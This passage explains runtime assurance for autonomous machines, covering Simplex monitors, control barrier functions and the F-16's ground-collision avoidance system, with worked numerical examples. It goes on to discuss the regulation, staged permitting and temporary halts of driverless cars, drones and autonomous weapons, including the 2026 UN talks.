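- The main controller does the job well, but nobody has fully verified it. It can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot.
- The backup controller does much less, such as braking to a stop or holding a hover.
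- The monitor predicts whether the machine is about to leave the backup's recoverable set, meaning the states from which this particular backup can still bring it to safety.
- The switch decides whose commands reach the actuators.

At each check, the monitor may leave the main controller in charge only if every state the machine could reach before the next check lies in the backup's recoverable set. Otherwise it has to switch to the backup immediately, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

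The backup also has to bring the machine to a state where it can safely remain. A car can park and a delivery drone can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit.

Because the safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works, developers can update that controller without verifying the monitor and backup again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller. If the backup kept taking over, a delivery drone would remain safe but complete few deliveries.

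Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends safely. Simulation works better for complicated machines, but errors in the model distort the prediction more as the manoeuvre gets longer.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking the backup controller by simulation during operation can make it unnecessary to verify it in advance. The backup generates an escape plan and the monitor tests it. If a new plan fails the test, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s this way, and the aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

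### When the monitor has to switch

In the numerical model of an unstable machine, x′ = 2x + u, the command u is limited to 1 unit in either direction. A backup that applies full correction can recover the machine only if the deviation x is smaller than 0.5 in either direction, so the monitor has to switch to the backup before the deviation reaches that size.

Suppose the monitor measures x every T seconds and relies on nothing about the main controller. The worst command that controller could give between checks is full force in the wrong direction. From a starting deviation x₀, the machine would then reach

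x(T) = (x₀ + 0.5) · e<sup>2T</sup> − 0.5.

This has to stay below 0.5, so the monitor must switch once the deviation exceeds

x₀ = e<sup>−2T</sup> − 0.5.

With a check every 0.1 seconds, the threshold is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. With a check every 0.3 seconds, it is 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05, a tenth of the way to the boundary.

A low threshold causes needless interventions. Suppose the main controller is working correctly and gusts make the deviation vary around zero, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column of the table gives the share of checks at which the deviation would still exceed the threshold.

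| Time between checks | Switching threshold | Checks that would trigger a needless switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.40 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 s | 0.32 | 0.14% |
| 0.2 s | 0.17 | 9% |
| 0.3 s | 0.05 | 63% |
| 0.35 s | none possible | all |

With 0.35 seconds between checks, a wrong command could push even a perfectly balanced machine over the boundary before the next check. The monitor must also switch earlier to allow for any delay in the handover. If the backup needs 0.05 seconds to take effect, a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds has to switch at 0.24 instead of 0.32.

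The monitor can avoid most needless switches by examining the main controller's next command as well as the deviation. An algorithm from Hobbs and colleagues calculates where the command would take the machine and rejects the command only if that state is unsafe. Suppose the deviation is 0.2 and the checks are 0.3 seconds apart. A healthy controller with a gain of 4 commands −0.8, which would reduce the deviation to 0.04, so the monitor accepts the command. A faulty controller that commands +1 would increase the deviation to 0.78, so the backup takes over. This version assumes that the command stays the same until the next check and that the actuator carries it out.

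Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the deviation drops below the threshold, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. This switching, called chatter, wears out actuators. Setting a lower limit for returning control prevents it. With a limit of 0.1, the backup would need about 0.4 seconds of full correction to bring the deviation down from 0.32.

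### Trimming commands with control barrier functions

If a car's backup controller can only brake at full force, every intervention will jolt the passengers. A filter based on a control barrier function can respond more gently by changing the main controller's command only as much as safety requires.

The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. The filter accepts a command only if

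h′ ≥ −α · h

where h′ is the rate at which h would change under that command and α is a positive number. The machine may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly as the remaining distance shrinks. At the boundary h is zero, so h must not decrease any further and the machine can't cross.

For the upper boundary of the numerical model, h = 0.5 − x. With α = 2, the inequality becomes

−(2x + u) ≥ −2(0.5 − x), or u ≤ 1 − 4x.

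The table shows what the filter does to a main controller that wrongly keeps commanding +0.5.

| Deviation | Largest command allowed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

If a wrong command persists, the deviation approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. A gust could then push the machine over, so a designer would place the boundary of h further inside the recoverable set. This example needs only one subtraction and one multiplication. A machine with many variables and boundaries has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the one the main controller issued.

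Researchers disagree about whether such filters chatter. Hobbs and colleagues attribute chatter to switching and write that optimisation-based filters eliminate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a problem of filters based on control barrier functions, along with the computation they require, and prefers Simplex for machines with limited computing power. The limit in the example changes smoothly with the deviation, but it multiplies measurement noise by four, so a noisy sensor would produce a jittery command.

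### The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known runtime assurance system is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed for fighter aircraft. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014. The pilot is the main controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The computer continually predicts the path of this manoeuvre from the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the computer starts the manoeuvre.

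In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In two other blackouts, over Nevada, the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that the system had saved both pilots' lives.

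Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli arm, gave the same figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The count may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's undated page still describes the F-35 as due to get the system in June 2019. The US Navy will soon add it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

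The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. Together the figures imply that it could prevent about 73 per cent of all F-16 fatalities. Unlike the saves, which actually happened, this is an estimate. Neither the estimate nor the saves show how often the system missed a real danger or intervened without one.

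The developers of Auto GCAS worried about needless interventions. They ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", which put the system's main purpose last. Pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers count an activation as nuisance-free if it occurs less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still avoid the ground.

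Auto GCAS shows that a monitor with a simple backup can work for years on a fast aircraft. It is less direct evidence for monitors on autonomous machines, because the terrain hardly changes, one manoeuvre suits nearly every case, and a pilot is usually there to fly the aircraft if the monitor is not working.

### Standards and everyday practice

ASTM International published ASTM F3269, the first standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft. Its first version follows the Simplex architecture, and its second also allows other kinds of filter. Developers can use the standard to support approval of a complicated controller that they can't verify by traditional methods.

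F3269 also covers aircraft with several backups, for example one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of forbidden airspace. These can conflict. If a drone is about to hit a hill and enter forbidden airspace, separate backups have to act one at a time, and climbing over the hill first may take the drone into the forbidden airspace. A single system that accounts for both dangers can choose a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

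Many developers use simpler checks. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of specialists, 40 per cent of them from the space industry, that received 34 answers on how they monitor autonomous components in operation.

| Monitoring method | Share |
|---|---|
| Checking that variables stay within a range | 29% |
| Checking requirements | 21% |
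| Checking that a command had its intended effect | 16% |

A range check would catch an infinite joint angle on a robot arm, but not an altimeter that reads zero when a drone is 20 metres up, because zero is a normal altitude. Checking the effect of a command reveals more. If the motors stop for a landing and the drone accelerates downwards, it can't have been on the ground.

When a check fails, the most common response is to notify a human operator (30 per cent), followed by handing control to one (20 per cent). Half of the responses therefore depend on a person, who may need several seconds to understand the situation. Survey respondents could choose several answers, and the percentages add up to about 100, so they are probably percentages of all answers chosen, not of respondents.

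Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues published their survey in 2025 but collected the answers between April and June 2019, so practice may have changed since. Rule-based algorithms were then the most common way to build autonomous components, at 35 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for machine learning. Only 19 per cent of respondents specifically checked the software and other material they had reused, and 25 per cent had found bugs caused by reuse.

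### New research on missions and mixed systems

A machine can stay safe and still fail at its task, like the PX4 drone that circles a waypoint indefinitely after a change to its home altitude. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor for such failures. Before a simulated car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if the car would collide, miss a checkpoint, enter a forbidden zone or use up its fuel allowance.

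The researchers put faults into the car's high-level commands and ran each of six configurations 108 times. With a conventional Simplex monitor, the car completed 44 per cent of its missions, no more than it did without a monitor. With the new monitor, it completed 73 per cent. The conventional monitor, which checked only for dangers on the road, detected none of the mission faults.

The car completed just over half of its missions when the monitor predicted one or two steps ahead, and 72 per cent when it predicted four. Predicting more than four steps ahead brought almost no further gain. In runs without faults, a four-step monitor rejected 8 per cent of acceptable commands, compared with 1 per cent for a one-step monitor.

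The backup controller took over in all 30 missions that still failed, but it could not save them. It could only keep to the lane and slow down, which did not help enough in dense traffic or when the checkpoints were awkwardly placed. A better monitor would have rescued few of these runs, because the existing one had already detected the problem in most of them.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for hybrid systems, which combine separate modes, such as "accelerate" and "brake", with continuous movement. The monitor can suppress a command, delay it or insert a new one. In the paper's example, a faulty cruise control sends one command a second to a car that must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front.

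| Time | Command from the cruise control | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Accelerate | Delays it until 1.29 s, when the gap passes 100 m |
| 5.22 s | None | Inserts "hold speed" as the gap falls below 100 m |
| 9 s | Accelerate | Suppresses it, with the gap at 79 m |
| 10.67 s | None | Inserts "slow down" as the gap falls below 70 m |

Without the monitor, the gap eventually shrinks to less than 10 metres. Because the monitor can act between the one-second ticks, it needs a smaller safety margin than one that has to wait for the next check. It responded to commands in 4.67 milliseconds on average. The method works only for models simple enough for a computer to calculate which states are reachable, and Sarwar and colleagues have not yet tested it with noisy sensors or on real hardware.

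The example also assumes that the car in front keeps driving at 50 km/h. The formula behind the monitor's limits permits a car 40 metres behind to travel at up to 85 km/h. That car would need 46 metres to stop at the formula's braking rate, so the monitor would not prevent a collision if the car in front crashed and stopped dead.

### What if the monitor is wrong?

The main objection to runtime assurance is that the monitor also relies on assumptions, which may fail at the same time as the main controller's. If a monitor on Amazon's drones had taken its altitude from the same lidar, it would also have wrongly concluded that the drones had landed. Hakuto-R's filter, itself a kind of monitor, rejected the correct altitude. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, as AFRL explains, so an error in either could make it act too late or unnecessarily.

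A monitor can lose most of its benefit if it shares a sensor with the main controller. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 100. If the misses are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 hours. If a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those, one gets through about every 9,200 hours.

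The most direct remedy is a separate sensor of a different type. Rain that causes an error in a lidar is unlikely to cause the same error in a pressure sensor. On the delivery drone, air pressure readings can distinguish 20 metres from zero, which is enough to block a command to stop the motors in mid-air. They are a poor guide to the exact moment of touchdown, because changes in the weather can shift them by several metres.

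Designers can also have the software check its assumptions directly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each component declare the conditions it needs and report "unknown" or a degraded status when they no longer hold. In the numerical model, a command of −0.8 at a deviation of 0.2 should reduce the deviation at a rate of 0.4 per second. If the deviation shrinks at only 0.08 per second, the control power has fallen by 40 per cent. The monitor can detect this while the machine is still far from the boundary.

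Designers then have to decide what the machine does when a check fails. Auto GCAS doesn't activate if a system it depends on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. That makes sense with a pilot on board, but on a drone it would leave only the possibly faulty main controller, so the drone needs a backup that can work without the suspect sensor.

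Conservative limits protect when nobody can check an assumption. If the designer of the numerical model allows for a 40 per cent loss of control power, the threshold for a check every 0.1 seconds falls from 0.32 to 0.19. Also allowing for a measurement error of 0.05 lowers it to 0.14. With the same gusts as before, a healthy controller would then exceed the threshold in about one check in six, instead of one in 700, and pilots of an aircraft like the F-16 would soon switch the monitor off.

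These remedies make a shared failure less likely but can't rule it out. Even so, a monitor performs only one check, so it relies on far fewer assumptions than the main controller, and reviewers have a better chance of verifying them all.

### Monitoring a whole fleet

A thousand drones will probably meet the conditions that reveal a false assumption, though a single drone may never meet them. Operators can combine the drones' data in safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 uses to keep a safety case up to date. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement passes the limit, the claim is false or its evidence is out of date, even if nobody has been hurt.

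Suppose a safety case claims that a drone's lidar and pressure sensor disagree by more than five metres on at most one landing in 10,000. A software update raises the rate to one in 500, and one disagreement in 20 lasts long enough to stop the motors. A fleet that makes 1,000 landings a day would then record about two disagreements a day instead of at most one every ten days. The operator could notice the change within a couple of days, while the first crash would come after ten days on average.

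An indicator works only if somebody thought of the assumption it checks and the machines record the right data. Amazon's engineers could have tracked disagreements between the lidar and another height sensor, but only if they had expected the lidar to go wrong. The qualification problem therefore limits fleet monitoring, just as it limits rules, training and testing.

Incident reports can reveal unexpected problems, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Recalls take longer still, because the company has to investigate the problem and develop a remedy. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues mention Tesla's 2023 recall of 362,758 vehicles because its driver assistance software might cause crashes. Waymo took about three months to replace the software behind its school-bus violations, and the violations continued after the replacement.

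Every car in a fleet usually runs the same software, so the harm from a fault grows with the size of the fleet and the time taken to fix it. Suppose a new release causes one injury per 100,000 trips, the fleet makes 50,000 trips a day, and a fix takes 30 days. About 15 people would be injured. If the company first installed the release on 2 per cent of its cars, the expected number of injuries in those 30 days would be 0.3. But those cars would cause only one injury every 100 days on average, so a trial that tracked only injuries would probably end before it revealed the fault. The company would have to look for more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking or interventions by the monitor.

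Fleet monitoring does little for a machine that flies only once, such as the Mars Polar Lander, or for the first flight of a new design, such as Ariane 5.

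## Whether to regulate such systems or ban them

Fleet monitoring produces data only after somebody has allowed the fleet to operate. Before that, a government has to decide on incomplete evidence whether to permit an autonomous system, restrict it or ban it. Supporters of standards can make this argument:

1. Accidents come from assumptions that nobody examined, not from autonomy as such.
2. Standards can expose those assumptions and limit the harm when one of them is false.
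3. The remaining risk is acceptable, given the benefits or the risks of having people do the same job.
4. Governments should therefore require standards instead of banning the systems.

The argument is much stronger for cars than for weapons.

### Whether autonomy itself is the danger

False assumptions also cause accidents when people are in charge, as they did on the Boeing 737 MAX. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a military example from 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot battery's software mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile. The system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed, as it had in many exercises. A human operator had to approve the launch and did, and the Tornado's crew died.

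Autonomy affects how much damage follows a mistake. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before a person can correct it. For a weapon, this depends on its ammunition, range and speed, and on the delay before anyone can intervene. Suppose 100 launchers with four missiles each share a fault that makes friendly aircraft look hostile. If operators approve every launch and the army halts the system after two mistakes, it loses two aircraft. If nobody can stop the launchers, it could lose up to 400. People also make mistakes, but thousands of people are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

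False assumptions start the accident, but they are only part of the danger, because autonomy can also remove the person who would have stopped it.

### Whether standards can limit the harm

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is encouraging evidence that safety standards can work. The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced strict rules for design, materials, construction and testing. At the old rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only one, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Other improvements in submarines may explain part of the difference. Scharre also doubts that many armed forces could apply such rigour to all their autonomous weapons.

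A deeper objection is that some conditions can't be foreseen. Scharre draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly will eventually combine in a way nobody predicted. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaking seal shut down two pumps. Somebody had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open, and the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover it.

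Supporters of standards can reply that Prokop classed only 16 per cent of serious software incidents as unforeseeable, and that a limit can work even if nobody foresees the cause of a failure. A speed cap, for example, reduces the force of a collision whatever caused it. This reply is good where a limit keeps the worst outcome small, but weaker where rare failures have many chances to occur. Scharre imagines a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter. At that rate, a million encounters would produce about 100 such attacks.

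Rules can also go unenforced. After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. That December, the agency estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its service life without a correction. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about its San Francisco collision. The report omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

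Inspectors could easily enforce a ban on driverless cars because they can see an empty driver's seat. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to check, because the same drone might attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software.

### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. If an automated fleet drove a billion miles a year at half that rate, its crashes would kill about six people a year, compared with about 12 if humans drove the same distance. A ban would therefore result in about six more deaths a year.

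An average can obscure the danger of a fault shared by every car. Suppose there is also a chance each year that a bad update kills 50 people before the company can stop the fleet. If that chance is above 12 per cent, the expected deaths from bad updates exceed six a year and the ban saves lives. Installing each update on a few cars first would reduce the number of deaths, so the case against a ban depends on both how well the cars drive and how the company releases its software.

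Opponents can answer that deaths are irreversible, whereas a government can lift a ban later. This is a good reason to wait when evidence is likely to arrive soon and the benefit is small, as with faster parcel delivery. It is less persuasive for a car that is already safer than human drivers, because deaths during the delay are also irreversible.

Whether the public has consented to the risk is harder to settle by counting deaths. Unlike a robotaxi passenger, the woman whom the Cruise car dragged never accepted that risk. In August 2023, less than two months before that collision, California's Public Utilities Commission had let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services over the objections of San Francisco officials.

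One reply is that pedestrians don't individually consent to new human drivers either, and that elected governments license drivers on everyone's behalf. That reply works only if the public can see the safety evidence and influence the decision, and false reports to regulators undermine both.

### Road vehicles

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible tests, continuous monitoring after release and a recorder for safety data. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, discusses the draft and explains that the framework relies on a safety case instead of a single performance figure.

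These requirements closely match the argument for standards, but assessors will find it difficult to compare a system with a human driver. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system kills no more than 1.2 people per 100 million miles, a manufacturer would have to drive it about 250 million miles without a death, according to the formula for failure-free testing. A manufacturer can't drive that far before every release, so assessors will have to rely on simulation, data on less serious crashes and the reasoning in the safety case.

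The forum adopted two versions of the rules under separate treaties. Countries that apply one of them, UN Regulation 185, recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the draft of that regulation reached the Secretary-General on 28 July and countries then had six months to object, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

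The other version is Global Technical Regulation 26, which member countries may write into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The United States belongs only to the treaty behind this version.

CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, reports in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that suppliers' engineers helped write the framework. Regulators need that expertise, but the suppliers' involvement is also a reason for independent audits. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, regards the rules as a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

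Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, sets a similar benchmark. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", or for safer roads overall. The standard for vehicles is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. The Act also makes a company, not the person in the car, responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, after pilots starting in 2026.

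Federal regulators in the United States have mainly acted after problems appear. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, companies report crashes, and NHTSA investigates defects and oversees recalls. California requires companies to get permission first. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. Waymo's recalls show that the federal approach can correct faults, but that cars may meet the same hazard again while the company looks for a lasting remedy.

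### Drones beyond the operator's sight

The main US rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, normally requires the operator to keep the drone in sight. Companies that want to fly further currently rely on "a web of waivers and exemptions", according to the National Business Aviation Association's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025). On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would cover how drones are made, flown and kept apart from other aircraft. It would apply at low altitudes and not allow drones to carry people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

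The White House has been reviewing the FAA's final Part 108 rule since 10 July 2026, and the FAA's legal deadline is 7 December. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the review was still going on.

The most disputed provision would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to give way to a drone. Exceptions would apply near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on the provision in January 2026. Ryan adds that a later GAO report found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

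This provision relies on pilots to see the drone in time, because a drone that locates other aircraft by their broadcasts can't detect one that isn't broadcasting. If a pilot spots the drone at 500 metres and the two approach each other at 80 metres per second, the pilot has about six seconds to turn away. The FAA can test whether pilots see drones early enough by measuring how far away they notice drones of different sizes, and could then require brighter lights or better sensors. A ban on all flights beyond the operator's sight would prevent these collisions, but it would end uses such as inspecting remote power lines, which can spare people dangerous work.

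### Why weapons are different

Scharre's paper is about safety, not law or morality. He assumes that some autonomous weapons could be used lawfully, for example against undersea military vessels where no civilians are present. He concludes that even then some failures are inevitable, so the military need would have to be very strong to justify using them. He recommends keeping a person involved in the decision wherever possible, but does not call for a general ban.

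The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 also regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. Its 2023 version requires that the weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The weapons must work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and operate only within the time and area their commanders intended. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target.

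Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, calls for an international treaty that bans "killer robots" and ensures human control over force. One of its objections is that such weapons reduce people to data. This objection would apply even if the weapons never malfunctioned, so better testing can't resolve it.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would allow others under strict limits on their targets, duration and area of use, and strict requirements for supervision. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to start negotiating a new protocol that November.

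Scharre's analysis supports part of the ICRC's position. Autonomy can be useful against missiles, which may arrive too fast for people to respond. But soldiers on foot move slowly enough for an operator to approve each shot, so Scharre considers the military value of autonomous weapons against people "questionable, at best". Because these weapons offer little benefit and pose a high risk to civilians, they fail the test of acceptable risk even apart from the moral objection.

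An enemy weakens the argument from testing in several ways:

- **Chosen conditions.** Suppose a weapon misidentifies its target in one situation out of 10,000. Random tests would suggest that it is very reliable, but an enemy who finds that situation can recreate it at every encounter.
- **Unknown opponents.** Armies don't share their software with their enemies, so nobody can test in advance how two hostile systems will interact.
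- **Secrecy.** A carmaker can publish the conditions its cars can't handle, and outsiders can check the list. An army that published such a list would be telling the enemy how to defeat its weapons.
- **No referee.** US share prices fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes on 6 May 2010, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators responded with automatic halts in trading, but in a war nobody has the authority to stop both sides.

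Military testers can hire specialists to play the enemy, but they can't show that a real enemy won't find a weakness the specialists missed. Requiring a person to approve each attack gives some protection because people can question a signal that makes no sense. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that five American missiles had been launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would use far more, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm.

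### The 2026 treaty talks

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

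Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the two countries weakened the proposal over several days. By Saturday morning, 21 November, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone. The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, warned that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology while the talks dragged on.

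Three days later, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to pursue it outside the convention, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A new treaty could discourage its members from building autonomous weapons and make it harder for other states to justify using them. But Russia and the United States joined neither ban, so a similar treaty might not bind the states whose weapons matter most. The convention's members didn't agree on binding standards in Geneva either, so the failure there doesn't show that standards are the better choice for weapons.

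### Operating limits and staged permits

Governments can also stop short of a ban by setting operating limits on where, when or how fast a system may run. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways but let its cars continue on other roads. Such limits work best when the machine can easily detect that it has reached the boundary. A car can locate a freeway on its map much more reliably than it can estimate the depth of water on a flooded road.

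Staged permits allow wider use of a system as evidence accumulates. The FAA calls its method a "phased, incremental approach" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. It ran a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020 and a follow-up that ended in 2025. A further phase will study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to Daleo (2026), in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*.

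A simple calculation shows how large the next stage can be. After N trips without a serious accident, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most about 3/N. If the next stage allows k times as many trips, the expected number of serious accidents is at most

(3/N) × kN = 3k.

After 10,000 clean trips, another 10,000 should bring no more than three serious accidents on average. Allowing a million trips next could bring up to 300. A software update or a move to a rainier city should also count as a new stage, even if the number of trips doesn't grow.

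### Temporary halts

A temporary halt stops a system while investigators find out what went wrong. The three cases in the table had very different conditions for resuming.

| System | Who stopped it | How long | Conditions for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA, after regulators in other countries | March 2019 to November 2020 in the US | New software, wiring changes, pilot training and a check flight for each aircraft |
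| Cruise robotaxis | The California DMV | From October 2023, with no end date | Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that its cars were safe |
| YFQ-42A | General Atomics | 6 April to late May 2026 | A joint review with the Air Force, a software change and its approval by technical authorities |

The FAA's conditions for the 737 MAX addressed the assumptions that had failed. The new MCAS software had to compare both angle-of-attack sensors instead of relying on one, activate only once each time the angle became too high, and never push harder than pilots could counter with the control column. The FAA also required pilots to practise in a simulator instead of assuming they would respond correctly. It published its conditions, which let outside experts check them.

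The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. A software update could correct the cars' response to a collision but not restore trust in the company's reports. Cruise later resumed some driving with people behind the wheel. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, when Cruise still lacked permission to run driverless cars in California.

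General Atomics stopped flying the YFQ-42A voluntarily. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*, the company said only that flights would resume "when deemed appropriate". Ground tests continued, and on 21 May General Atomics announced that the aircraft was flying again. It did not publish the tests that the corrected autopilot had to pass, so outsiders can't judge whether the review also looked for other wrong figures in the software. A short, private review is easier to defend for a prototype flying over a desert than for an aircraft carrying passengers.

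All three halts came after a crash or an injury, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash. Regulators could instead agree with the operator in advance on what would trigger a halt, such as a set number of conflicting readings from a drone's height sensors. The operator would then have to stop before anyone was hurt, and would know which tests it had to pass before flying again.
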